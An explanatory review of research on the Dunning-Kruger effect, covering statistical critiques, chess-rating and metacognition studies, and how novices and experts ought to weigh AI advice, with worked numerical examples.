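For *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski asked 929 people to rate their intelligence compared with others by marking one of 25 boxes, which ran from very low to very high. The participants then took an intelligence test in which they had to find the missing piece of a pattern.

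General optimism and evenly spread noise produce a straight line when self-ratings are plotted against IQ, with people scattered equally around it at every level of ability. Gignac and Zajenkowski therefore looked for departures from this pattern. If less intelligent people know less about their own intelligence, their self-ratings might be more scattered. The Glejser test checks this by fitting a line, measuring how far each person is from it and correlating those distances with IQ. The correlation was −0.05, so IQ accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the distances.

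They also checked whether the line was curved. If self-ratings follow ability loosely among the less able and closely among the more able, the line should be nearly flat on the left and steeper on the right. Adding the square of IQ to the equation, which allows for a curve, did not improve the fit.

Both checks avoid subtracting the test score from the self-rating, the step that lets luck on the test distort the result. But the check on scatter, the Glejser test, can miss the kind of ignorance that Kruger and Dunning described. If everyone in the bottom quarter believed they were at the 60th percentile, their self-ratings would show no scatter even though they had no insight into how they differed. Gignac himself questioned using the Glejser test for this purpose in 2022.

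The straight line was also shallow. Correa, Kneib and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the same data in *Assessing Potential Heteroscedasticity in Psychological Data* and got a slope of 0.34. By their equation, a person with an IQ of 85 would rate themselves at about 118, which is 33 points too high, and a person with an IQ of 115 would rate themselves at about 128, which is 13 points too high. Feld and colleagues also found a shallow line and called it a Dunning-Kruger effect, while Gignac and Zajenkowski concluded from a similar line that there was little or no effect.

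Correa and colleagues also reported four tests for uneven scatter and called the evidence inconclusive, because two tests detected it, with p-values just under 0.03, and two did not. But with a correlation of only −0.05, any steady rise or fall in scatter across the IQ range must be slight, whichever tests are right.

### What a box on a scale means

Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the boxes to IQ scores in equal steps of five points, from 40 for the first box to 160 for the last. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected that people were unlikely to mean these scores. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about one person in a hundred reaches. Someone who marks box 20 out of 25 more likely means that they are smarter than about 80% of people, which is an IQ of about 112. Box 10 became 85, but someone who marks it probably means something closer to 95. The conversion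 therefore hid some of the overestimation by people with low IQs and exaggerated it among people with high IQs.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *the dunning kruger of disproving dunning kruger*, made the same objection and converted the averages back into percentiles. The bottom quarter was at about the 14th percentile but placed itself somewhere between the 60th and 64th. The top quarter was at about the 84th but placed itself between the 68th and 72nd. This is the familiar Dunning-Kruger graph, but it does not refute Gignac and Zajenkowski, because noise and optimism alone can produce it.

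The objection is also weaker against their two tests than against their IQ figures. As they noted in the original paper, converting the boxes in equal steps cannot change the test results, which are the same for the raw box numbers. The objection therefore depends on whether people think of the boxes as equally spaced. In Hiller's conversion, one box is worth 1.5 IQ points in the middle of the scale and 7.5 at the top. Since most people marked boxes above the middle, his version should bend the line upward, as the Dunning-Kruger effect predicts. It should also increase the scatter among people who rate themselves highly, which the effect does not predict.

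In *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), Gignac and Zajenkowski tried Hiller's conversion and again found no evidence for the effect. That settles the question for his conversion, but not for other ways people might read the boxes. Hiller admits he has not tested his assumption about how people read them. He recommends asking people for a percentile or a predicted score instead, which would avoid the guesswork. According to Gignac and Zajenkowski, the one study of self-rated intelligence that had used percentiles also largely failed to support the effect.

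### Eighteen tests instead of one

Another way to reduce noise is to measure ability and self-ratings many times. In *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) used a study that has followed people born in Britain in a single week of 1970. They combined 18 tests, taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, into one measure of ability. They combined seven questions from ages 10 and 16, such as whether the children thought they were clever or good at mathematics, into one self-rating. Their main analysis covered 4,429 people.

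This time the line was curved. At one standard deviation below average ability, self-ratings rose by about 0.32 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability, compared with about 0.79 at one standard deviation above average. Kruger and Dunning's explanation predicts this pattern, and it remained when Adamecz and colleagues left out the highest and lowest scorers. Girls rated themselves about 0.3 standard deviations lower than boys of the same ability, but the curve had a similar shape for both, so a difference in general optimism did not create the curve.

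These data do show a curve, but it is small. A straight line accounted for 25.0% of the variation in self-ratings, and the curve for 27.6%. Adamecz and colleagues describe this as a 10% improvement, because the 2.6-point difference is about a tenth of 25. They compare it with the 1.1% improvement found by Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden (2023), who applied Gignac and Zajenkowski's methods to a national survey in the United States and reported a modest effect. They also compare it with the 2 to 4% that Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed as the smallest improvement worth caring about. If those figures are shares of all the variation, as is usual, they should be compared with 2.6%, not 10%.

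When Adamecz and colleagues replaced the scores with percentile ranks, the improvement fell from 10% to 2%, or roughly half a percentage point of the total variation. Much of the curve therefore depends on how far apart people are placed at the ends of the two scales. The same doubt applies to the American survey, because Dunkel and colleagues built their self-ratings from one question with six possible answers and another with four.

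Combining many tests makes luck a poor explanation for the curve. But the study cannot show whether anyone overrated themselves, because Adamecz and colleagues rescaled both measures to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes any general optimism from the data. It also makes the slope of a straight line through the data equal to the correlation, which cannot exceed 1. This kind of analysis would therefore have found an average slope below 1 even if the most able children had been the most overconfident.

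The curve may not appear for every ability, either. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* compared people's absolute and relative ratings of their own creativity and found little sign of the effect.

### Chess players who know their rating

Tournament chess ratings measure skill much better than a short test does. Chess organizations give each player a public rating, usually on a scale called Elo, and update it as the player wins and loses. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years.

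On average, the players said their true ability was 89 points above their rating. By the Elo formula, a player rated 89 points above an opponent should score about five-eighths of the available game points against them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60% of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and the top-rated players were accurate.

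Ratings can lag behind the skill of players who are improving quickly, so those players would be right to say they deserved higher ones. Heck and colleagues therefore checked the ratings again a year later. Only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they had claimed, so rating lag evidently does not explain most of these players' claims.

Luck in the ratings cannot explain much of this, since most players' ratings reflect a long record of games. The study is the best evidence that weaker performers overrate themselves more even when the measure of skill is good. It fits Kruger and Dunning's explanation rather badly, though UCLA Anderson Review calls it perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the Dunning-Kruger effect. A weak player may not understand why a move was bad, but they can still judge how good they are from their rating. Their optimism looks more like hope, or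 a belief that their best games show their real strength.

These players also knew their level far better than the students in Maastricht did. Elo ratings span more than 2,000 points, so with an average error of 89 points, weak players are still well aware that they are weak. In chess, k is probably much closer to 1 than to 0.4.

In the earlier *Overconfidence in tournaments*, Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) asked poker and chess players to forecast how they would do against the others in a tournament. Both groups were too optimistic, but the chess players' forecasts were informative, while the poker players' were otherwise random guesses. Luck plays a larger part in poker, and players know less about the competition. The study also found support, among the chess players, for the idea that unskilled people are unaware of their lack of skill. Together, the two chess studies suggest that good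 feedback greatly improves people's sense of how they compare with others but doesn't remove their optimism.

### Are the ablest the most overconfident?

Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, argue that overconfidence evolved as an honest signal of ability. Overconfidence leads to bad decisions, but those decisions harm able people less, and able people also gain more from being recognized as able. Other people are therefore right to be impressed by overconfidence. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, limits the harm, and it doesn't spoil the signal because it usually stays hidden.

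If this theory is right, overconfidence should increase with ability, and Dawson and de Meza report that it does. According to the University of Bath, where Dawson works, they analyzed replication datasets with thousands of participants, using a method that allows for randomness in both test scores and people's predictions of them. The university's announcement gives the direction of the result but no estimates, so it does not show how far above 1 their k is.

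Some arithmetic shows when such a reversal is possible. If people do not know how lucky they were, luck flattens the line, so that:

observed slope of self-ratings = k × reliability of the test

Dividing the observed slope by the reliability therefore gives k, which is above 1 only if the reliability is lower than the observed slope. In the 1999 grammar test, the top quarter scored 7.2 questions higher than the bottom quarter and guessed their scores to be 4.0 higher, a slope of about 0.56. If the test had a reliability of 0.5, k would be 1.1, and the better students would be more overconfident. In the 1999 logic test, the top quarter guessed slightly lower scores for themselves than the bottom quarter did, so no correction for luck could reverse the pattern. The observed slope for the Maastricht exam was 0.23. The pattern would reverse only if luck accounted for more than three quarters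 of the variation in grades, and in that case the grades could not have correlated at 0.60 with the students' earlier grades, as they did.

The grammar example also depends on when people rate themselves. The students in 1999 guessed their scores after taking the test, so they already knew about some of their luck, such as whether the questions happened to suit them. Suppose the luck they knew about made up 20% of the variation in scores. It would account for 0.2 of the observed slope of 0.56, leaving 0.36. Dividing by the reliability of 0.5 gives a k of 0.7, and the weaker students are again the more overconfident ones. Feld and colleagues show that using a second test as an instrument avoids this problem, because luck on the first test is unrelated to scores on the second, whether or not people noticed it.

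Randomness in the predictions is harder to deal with, because it can reflect either chance errors or caution. If some people guess too high and others too low by chance, their errors cancel out among people of equal skill, and correcting for them leaves k unchanged. But people who are unsure of their skill also tend to guess near the average, which makes k smaller. Suppose people's rough impressions of their own skill rise by 1.2 points for each point of real skill. If everyone cautiously reports a number halfway between their impression and the average, the reports will rise by only 0.6 points. The weakest people will then be the most overconfident in their reports, even though the strongest are the most overconfident in their impressions. A model that removes the caution could therefore reverse the sign of the relationship between skill and overconfidence without contradicting the results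 in Maastricht.

If the question is how wrong people's stated beliefs are, their reports matter more than the impressions behind them. The exam and chess studies are better evidence on that question than the reversal, because the exam study used an independent second measure of skill and the chess study used a long public record.

Whether overconfidence rises or falls with skill can also depend on who takes part. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes research by Carmen Sanchez and Dunning on what they call the beginner's bubble. People with no experience of a task were not overconfident, but they became so after a little learning, and their skill caught up with their confidence only later. Overconfidence would therefore rise with skill in a group of complete beginners and people with a few hours of practice, but fall with skill in a group of people with a few hours of practice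 and experts.

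## Whether weak performers fail to notice their own mistakes

Correcting total scores for luck can show how much weak performers overrate themselves, but not whether they can tell which of their answers are wrong. Kruger and Dunning argued that judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it, which implies that weak performers often can't tell. Researchers now call this the dual-burden account, after a phrase in the 1999 paper. It does not apply to archery, because a beginner can see when an arrow has missed.

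The account can mean two things. The weaker reading is that someone who barely understands a puzzle has little information about which option is right, and so has little information about whether she picked it. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that this is almost bound to be true. Kruger and Dunning seem to have meant the stronger claim that unskilled people are also worse at using the information they have.

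### Confidence in each answer

A single estimate of a total score cannot test either claim. A student who overestimates her score may be unable to spot her mistakes, or may spot them but be reluctant to admit to a bad result. Even an exact estimate may come from good insight or a lucky guess.

McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, describe a survey of 2,043 hospital visitors who took a quiz about Covid-19 and then rated their knowledge of the disease out of 10. The bottom quarter got about 35% of the answers right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated themselves at about 7. By that measure, the least knowledgeable were badly overconfident. But when people rated how certain they were of each answer, the bottom quarter were considerably less certain than the top quarter.

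Researchers can also use confidence ratings for each answer to calculate metacognitive sensitivity, often as the area under a curve. If a student gets five out of ten questions right, for example, her metacognitive sensitivity is how well her confidence ratings separate the five right answers from the five wrong ones.

| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 3 | 1 |
| Fairly sure | 1 | 1 |
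| Guessing | 1 | 3 |

If only "sure" counts as confident, she was confident in 60% of her right answers and 20% of her wrong ones. If "fairly sure" counts too, the figures are 80% and 40%. If every answer counts, both are 100%. Each pair gives a point on a graph, with the figure for wrong answers on the horizontal axis and the figure for right answers on the vertical axis. The area under the curve joining these points, starting from zero, is 0.74.

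This area is also the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means that her ratings separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and an area of 1 means that they separate them perfectly. If she had given higher ratings throughout but ranked her answers in the same order, the area would be the same.

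The area does depend on skill, however. Suppose Ana and Ben take a test of 100 questions with two options each. Ana knows 80 of the answers, Ben knows 20, and both guess the rest, knowing exactly when they are guessing. Half of their guesses are right, so Ana gets 90 right and Ben gets 60. Ana's area is 0.94 and Ben's is 0.67, although neither is wrong about what they know. The areas differ because lucky guesses feel the same as unlucky ones, and lucky guesses make up 40 of Ben's 60 right answers but 10 of Ana's 90.

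Real data show the same problem. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures and found that the area was more than two standard deviations larger on the easiest versions of a task than on the hardest. We would therefore expect weak performers to have a smaller area even if nothing were wrong with their self-judgment.

To allow for this, researchers also calculate metacognitive efficiency. They work out how much skill a person with ideal insight would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence, and divide that by the participant's actual skill. A ratio of 1 means people's confidence reflects all the information behind their answers, and a ratio of 0.7 means they lose 30% of it when they judge themselves. If unskilled people are worse at using the information they have, they should have lower efficiency as well as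 lower sensitivity.

### Two models of the same scores

In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (2021), Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths tried to find out from total scores alone whether weak performers are worse at judging their answers. They ran two studies, one on grammar and one on logic, each with 20 questions close to those in Kruger and Dunning's original tests. They recruited about 4,000 people online for each study and, after exclusions, had 3,515 in the grammar study and 3,543 in the logic study.

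They then compared two models. In both, people start with a belief about their ability and revise it after judging whether each of their answers was right. Some of those judgments are wrong, with a probability of ε. In the first model, ε is the same for everyone, and weak performers overrate themselves only because their starting belief pulls their estimates toward the middle. In the second model, ε falls as scores rise:

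ε = ε₀ − α × share of questions answered correctly

Here ε₀ is the error rate of a person who gets every question wrong, and α is how much lower the rate is for a person who gets every question right. The table shows the best-fitting values and how far each model's predictions were from people's estimates of their scores.

| Test | ε, first model | ε, second model (lowest to highest possible score) | Total squared error, first model | Total squared error, second model |
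|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.40 | 0.45 to 0.35 | 49,592 | 49,073 |
| Logic | 0.45 | 0.50 to 0.35 | 55,801 | 54,912 |

The second model fits better on both tests, and with so many participants the improvement is far too large to be chance. But it reduces the squared error by only 1.0% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. The first model accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's estimates in the grammar study, and the second for about 9%. In the logic study, the figures are about 4% and 5.5%. When Jansen and colleagues grouped people into quarters, as in the 1999 graph, the two models' lines were almost indistinguishable, so a difference in insight may exist but isn't needed to produce the graph.

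The evidence for that difference is also indirect, because Jansen and colleagues inferred ε from a slight curve in people's estimates of their total scores, rather than asking them how sure they were of each answer. They acknowledge that changing how firmly people hold their starting beliefs can have almost the same effect as changing ε. Weak performers might therefore judge single answers as well as anyone but be slower to change their minds about their ability. The values of ε are also hard to take literally, because they imply that even someone with a perfect score would misjudge 35% of their answers.

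### A direct test

For *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), Robert McIntosh, Sergio Della Sala and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh did ask people about each answer. Their study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. In each puzzle, 151 students and graduates chose which of two pieces completed a grid of shapes. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. In the next 90, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain").

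Weak performers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Sensitivity correlated at 0.66 with performance on the same puzzles and at 0.50 with skill on the earlier ones. But efficiency correlated with performance at only −0.13, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Weak performers therefore had less information about their answers but used it about as well as everyone else did. McIntosh and his colleagues excluded six people with extremely high efficiency ratios, but all six were weak performers, so including them would not have helped the dual-burden account.

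The result on efficiency is the strongest evidence against the idea that unskilled people are worse at judging themselves, although the measure is noisy. Rahnev found that the ratio had a day-to-day reliability of just 0.23 when calculated from 100 answers. The ratio also tends to be slightly lower on easier tasks. A small advantage for skilled people could therefore have gone unnoticed in Edinburgh, though probably not a large one.

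People at all levels of skill gave similar, fairly low ratings to their wrong answers. Strong performers rated their right answers much higher, but the weakest performers rated their right answers only slightly higher than strong performers rated their wrong ones. The weakest performers mainly failed to recognize when they were right, as with Ben's lucky guesses.

McIntosh and his colleagues conclude that weak performers were not overconfident, but their data show only that weak performers were less confident than strong ones. A person who is right half the time and 70% sure is overconfident, even if a better performer is 90% sure. The weakest people in the study did barely better than chance, yet their average confidence rating was 2.3, close to the middle of the 1-to-4 scale. McIntosh and his colleagues reply that the best performers gave about the same rating to their own mistakes, and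 that people may take a rating of 1 to mean they are sure they are wrong. This is plausible, but researchers cannot settle the question with such a scale because, as Fleming and Lau note, they can check a stated probability of 70% against how often people are right, but not a rating of 4.

The same limit applies to the 2026 study by McIntosh and colleagues, who tested 537 British adults on biology and probability. People who knew less were less confident in their answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how many answers were correct. People who were more skeptical of vaccines also tended to be less confident. These results count against the stereotype that ignorant people are surer than experts, but they do not show whether the least knowledgeable people were as unsure as they should have been.

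The Edinburgh team also asked whether poor insight explained why weak performers overestimated their rank. They used path analysis, which divides the link between two variables into parts that run through other variables. The link between skill and overestimation was −0.54, made up of −0.69 through performance and +0.15 through the measures of insight and confidence. Differences in insight and confidence therefore slightly reduced the Dunning-Kruger effect instead of causing it.

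Performance is part of the overestimation score, so this analysis was almost guaranteed to find a large path through performance. It confirms that poor insight was not needed to produce the pattern in this group, but it gives weaker support than the efficiency result for the study's claim that the data refute the dual-burden account.

### The exchange in The Psychologist

Nine months before that study appeared, Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, had defended the account against McIntosh and Della Sala's criticism, citing the work of Jansen and colleagues as support. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, replied that the difference in insight explained only a small fraction of the pattern, at the extreme ends of the range. The model Dunning favoured did fit better, but it made little difference, as his critics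 argued.

Dunning also argued that some evidence avoids the statistical problems. In a class of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 36 failed a test of it. Before watching a video of their performance, only three of those 36 recognized that they had failed, and only 17 did after watching it. The better-than-average effect doesn't explain this, because the students were judging whether they had met a fixed standard. The other 19 watched themselves fail and still did not recognize it, as one would expect from the dual-burden account.

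But Dunning does not say how many of the 59 students who passed thought they had failed. If nearly everyone in the class believed they had passed, those who failed did not have worse insight than the others, because they held the same belief and it happened to be false in their case. The video also helped 14 of the students who failed recognize their failure without further training, so part of their problem was that they had not been able to watch themselves. McIntosh and Della Sala did not discuss this example in their answer.

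Dunning cited a survey of 1,300 Americans in which about a third claimed to know as much as doctors and scientists about the causes of autism. According to Dunning, this group believed many myths about autism and knew the least about it. McIntosh and Della Sala objected that if the knowledge test includes some of those myths, finding that believers know less is measuring the same thing twice. This is a good objection to the link between myths and ignorance, but it does not explain why people who knew so little claimed to know as much as a doctor.

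McIntosh and Della Sala agree with Dunning that people can be truly overconfident when they use the wrong rule and believe it is the right one. Dunning described a question about how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded annually. The answer is £265, but some people assume the money grows by £5 each year and are quite confident that the answer is £200. Others, who have no firm theory of how interest works, are more aware that they don't know. Dunning concludes that the effect is strongest when people have a systematic misconception about the task.

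The 1999 card puzzles probably fit this description. The bottom quarter scored near zero but guessed that they had scored high, which suggests that they were consistently applying a wrong rule. That would also explain why a short training packet exposed most of their mistakes. The Edinburgh puzzles were different because people who could not work out the pattern had no particular reason to feel sure of either option.

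### Confident mistakes in the classroom

Two studies of students report evidence for the dual-burden account. The newer is *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a 2026 poster by Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien that is available only as a conference abstract. They gave 383 undergraduates a 20-question English test and asked them to judge the accuracy of each answer. Low performers were highly confident in their right and wrong answers alike.

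If the result holds up, weak performers in this study trusted most of their answers, while those in the Edinburgh study doubted most of theirs, though both groups had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. One possible reason is that a wrong sentence can sound natural to someone who learned the language that way, while a person stuck on an unfamiliar puzzle usually knows they are stuck. The abstract doesn't report effect sizes or whether low performers were as confident as high performers. Twenty answers per person are also too few to measure an individual's sensitivity well; Rahnev recommends at least 100.

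The older study, *Unskilled and unaware* (Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), had 653 first-year students in the United Arab Emirates estimate their score on a quiz and then rate their confidence in that estimate from 1 to 5. The bottom quarter scored 47% on average and guessed 71%. Their average confidence was 3.2, against 3.9 for the top quarter, which suggests some awareness that they might be wrong. But within the bottom quarter, the students whose estimates were furthest off were the most confident in them, whereas those furthest off in the top quarter were the least confident.

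A general tendency to feel sure of good news could produce this reversal, even if weak and strong students had equal insight into their errors. This is a simpler explanation than the 2024 study's, which is that weak students don't know how wrong they are. In every quarter, students who gave higher estimates were also more confident in them. Most large errors in the bottom quarter were overestimates, so the students furthest off had mostly given high estimates and felt sure of them. The top quarter underestimated their scores on average, so many of the students furthest off had given low estimates and felt unsure.

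### Who will notice a wrong answer

If weak performers know that they know little, they should doubt roughly as large a share of their mistakes as strong performers do. But they will also doubt many of their correct answers, so their doubts are less useful for finding the mistakes. All 10 of Ana's mistakes are among the 20 answers she doubts, and all 40 of Ben's are among the 80 he doubts. Ben judges his own knowledge perfectly but still needs to check most of the test.

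People who confidently hold a false rule are likely to miss the mistakes it causes, and rereading their answers will not help much if they apply the same rule again. The evidence is strongest for tasks like the card puzzles and compound interest, where one misconception leads to the same mistake each time. A low score alone does not show whether someone holds a false rule or is guessing. Someone who guesses £200 because she knows nothing about interest may well look it up, while someone certain that money grows by the same amount every year has no reason to.

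## When following AI more is not trusting it too much

Someone who doubts her own answer still has to decide whether the AI's answer is more likely to be right. That depends on how often each of them is right, so a novice and an expert who use the same AI and know exactly how good it is should follow it to different degrees.

### A benchmark for following advice

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. A novice working alone is right 60% of the time and an expert 85%, and their errors are independent of the AI's. Each person answers first, then sees the AI's answer and may switch. Switching only matters when the person and the AI disagree, and because the questions are yes-or-no, exactly one of them is then right.

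The novice and the AI disagree on 44 of 100 questions. The AI is right on 32 of these (80% × 40%) and the novice on 12 (20% × 60%), so the AI is right in about 73% of their disagreements. The expert and the AI disagree on 29 questions. The AI is right on 12 of these and the expert on 17, so the AI is right in only about 41% of their disagreements.

If neither person can tell which of her own answers are doubtful, the novice does best by always following the AI, which makes her right 80% of the time, and the expert does best by never following it, which makes her right 85% of the time. Wrong-advice acceptance, measured over cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, is then 100% for the novice and 0% for the expert, even though neither overtrusts the AI.

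This conclusion holds even if the person's errors and the AI's are not independent. The number of questions that only the AI gets right, minus the number that only the person gets right, equals the difference between their total scores. So whoever is more accurate overall is right more often than the other when they disagree.

The table shows what happens when beliefs about the AI change. Both people still know their own accuracy, and the AI is still right 80% of the time.

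| Person | Believed accuracy of the AI | Choice when they disagree | Final accuracy | Wrong-advice acceptance | Cost of the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 80% | Follows the AI | 80% | 100% | None |
| Novice | 95% | Follows the AI | 80% | 100% | None |
| Novice | 55% | Keeps her answer | 60% | 0% | 20 points |
| Expert | 80% | Keeps her answer | 85% | 0% | None |
| Expert | 90% | Follows the AI | 80% | 100% | 5 points |

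The novice in the second row overtrusts the AI, but she makes the same choices she would make if she knew how accurate it was. Her overtrust therefore doesn't reduce her accuracy, and nobody could detect it from her choices. Only the expert who overtrusts the AI and the novice who distrusts it lose accuracy.

Overtrust starts to lower the novice's accuracy once she has some idea of which of her answers are doubtful. Suppose she is right 90% of the time on an easy quarter of the questions and guesses on the rest, so she still gets 60% overall. If she keeps her easy answers and takes the AI's answers to the hard questions, she gets 82.5%. If she overtrusts the AI, believing it is right 95% of the time, she will follow it on the easy questions too and get 80%, which is 2.5 points lower.

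*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also argues for judging reliance by what the person could expect, and rejects the common definition of overreliance as accepting wrong advice. Suppose an AI gives the same prediction for two identical loan applicants, and only one repays. Under the common definition, following the prediction was appropriate for one applicant and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart.

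Most studies still grade reliance by outcomes. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. About ten used a scheme that counts overreliance whenever the AI and the person's final answer are both wrong, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Under that scheme, if the novice and the expert in the example ignored the AI completely, they would still be counted as overrelying on 40% and 15% of its wrong answers, respectively. Another ten studies looked at whether people changed their first answers, which excludes mistakes they had already made on their own, but these studies still grade each choice by whether the advice was correct.

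Raees and Papangelis object that people who follow an accurate system on everything are "merely complying with the system", and that appropriate reliance requires telling good advice from bad. That standard is reasonable for someone whose job is to catch the AI's errors. But a novice who cannot tell good advice from bad would be less accurate if they rejected some of the system's advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used lay people, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether novices overrely more than experts do.

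### Following too often or at the wrong times

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two ways of using advice badly. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she takes the AI's answer. They then compare three scores:

- the ideal score, from someone who knows how likely the person and the AI are to be right on each question and always picks the better bet
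- the constrained score, from the same ideal decision-maker when forced to follow the AI as often as the real person does
- the real person's score

Reliance loss is the gap between the ideal and constrained scores, or the points lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained and real scores, or the points lost by following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the improvement that ideal teamwork would bring over the person or the AI alone, whichever scores higher.

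For the novice with an easy quarter, the ideal score is 82.5%, which requires following the AI in about 85% of disagreements. If she follows it exactly that often but chooses the occasions at random, she scores about 77%. Her reliance loss is then zero, and her discrimination loss is about 5.5 percentage points.

She also accepts wrong advice about ten times in 100 questions and rejects right advice about five times. A researcher who counts errors would say she overrelies on the AI, yet she would get 80% by always following it. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published work. Teams of people and AI score below the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, but most of the lost accuracy seems to come from accepting its mistakes.

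Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school entrance questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have done better in almost every condition by always following it.

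These estimates probably overstate discrimination loss, because the main calculation assumes that an ideal person could have known the right answer in every case. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions using a coarser calculation that avoids this assumption.

The method can still mislabel a novice. If she cannot tell the easy questions from the hard ones and therefore always follows the AI, her reliance level is 100%, above the ideal 85%. Under Guo and colleagues' definitions, she is an overrelier and the whole 2.5-point shortfall is reliance loss. But she is doing the best she can with what she knows, and following the AI less often would help her only if she learned which answers to reject.

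### How much weight people give the advice

When the answer is a number, researchers often measure how far people move toward the AI:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 40, hears 60 from the AI and settles on 48 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. Whether that is too much depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent:

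ideal weight = person's error variance ÷ (person's error variance + AI's error variance)

Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is 20 for a novice, 10 for the AI and 5 for an expert. The ideal weight on the AI's answer is 0.8 for the novice and 0.2 for the expert. A study that found weights of 0.6 and 0.3 could truthfully report that novices give AI twice as much weight as experts do, even though the novices give it too little and the experts too much.

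Several recent studies report how much weight people gave AI advice but not how much they should have given it, so the results don't show whether people trusted the AI too much. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found an average weight of 0.41 in an experiment on choosing pension investments. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that 69 participants gave about equal weight to two AI advisers and a human expert.

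*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies how people use an AI's advice when they don't know how the AI produces it. In the experiment, 377 Americans saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person was to be over 21, before and after seeing the AI's opinion. Their estimates were on the correct side of 50% for about 62% of the faces before the advice and 66% after it. The AI was right about 76% of the time, so participants would have done much better by always following it. They also underestimated its accuracy. Even those who had read the 76% figure later estimated 68% on average.

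But participants did not always give the AI's answer too little weight. When they were almost certain that a person was under 21 and the AI said "over", they raised their average probability of "over" from 2.5% to 32%. Bayes' rule, applied to the AI's error rates, gives only about 7% if the AI's errors are independent of theirs. When they were only leaning toward "under", they raised it by about 8 percentage points, while the rule gives a rise of about 24.

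At face value, the same people gave the AI too much weight when they were sure of their own estimates and too little when they were unsure. However, people who are right 62% of the time probably have little reason to be 97.5% certain of anyone's age, so some of what looks like overtrust in the AI may be a sensible correction for overconfidence in themselves.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, directly estimated how much weight people give an AI's evidence. In their data, 315 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, saw advice from one of two 2024 models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but Kong and colleagues estimate that the workers gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of its ideal weight.

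The model measures evidence by the logarithm of the odds, so that independent pieces of evidence can be added. An AI that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, or 1.39 on this scale. A novice who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1, or 0.41. The difference of 0.98 corresponds to the AI's 73% chance of being right when they disagree. A weight of 0.285 reduces the AI's evidence from 1.39 to 0.40, just below the novice's own 0.41, so she keeps her answer and is right 60% of the time instead of the 80% she would get by following the AI.

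The real workers lost much less than that, because a discount changes a choice only when it is large enough to reverse it. They followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements, while a simulated rule that used the evidence better followed it in 92%. The rule would have raised their accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With the weaker Llama model, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because only the workers could read the AI's reasoning.

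The figure of 0.285 is also less exact than it looks. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by running each question up to 50 times, so the ideal person knows which questions are hard for the AI. The workers did not know this, which may explain part of the apparent discount. Such estimates also depend on modeling assumptions. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), a similar study of AI labels on online information, estimates the weight at 0.42 to 0.47 under one assumption about how choices reflect evidence and at 0.20 to 0.33 under another, so it does not give a single number. Both ranges indicate underweighting, but its size is uncertain.

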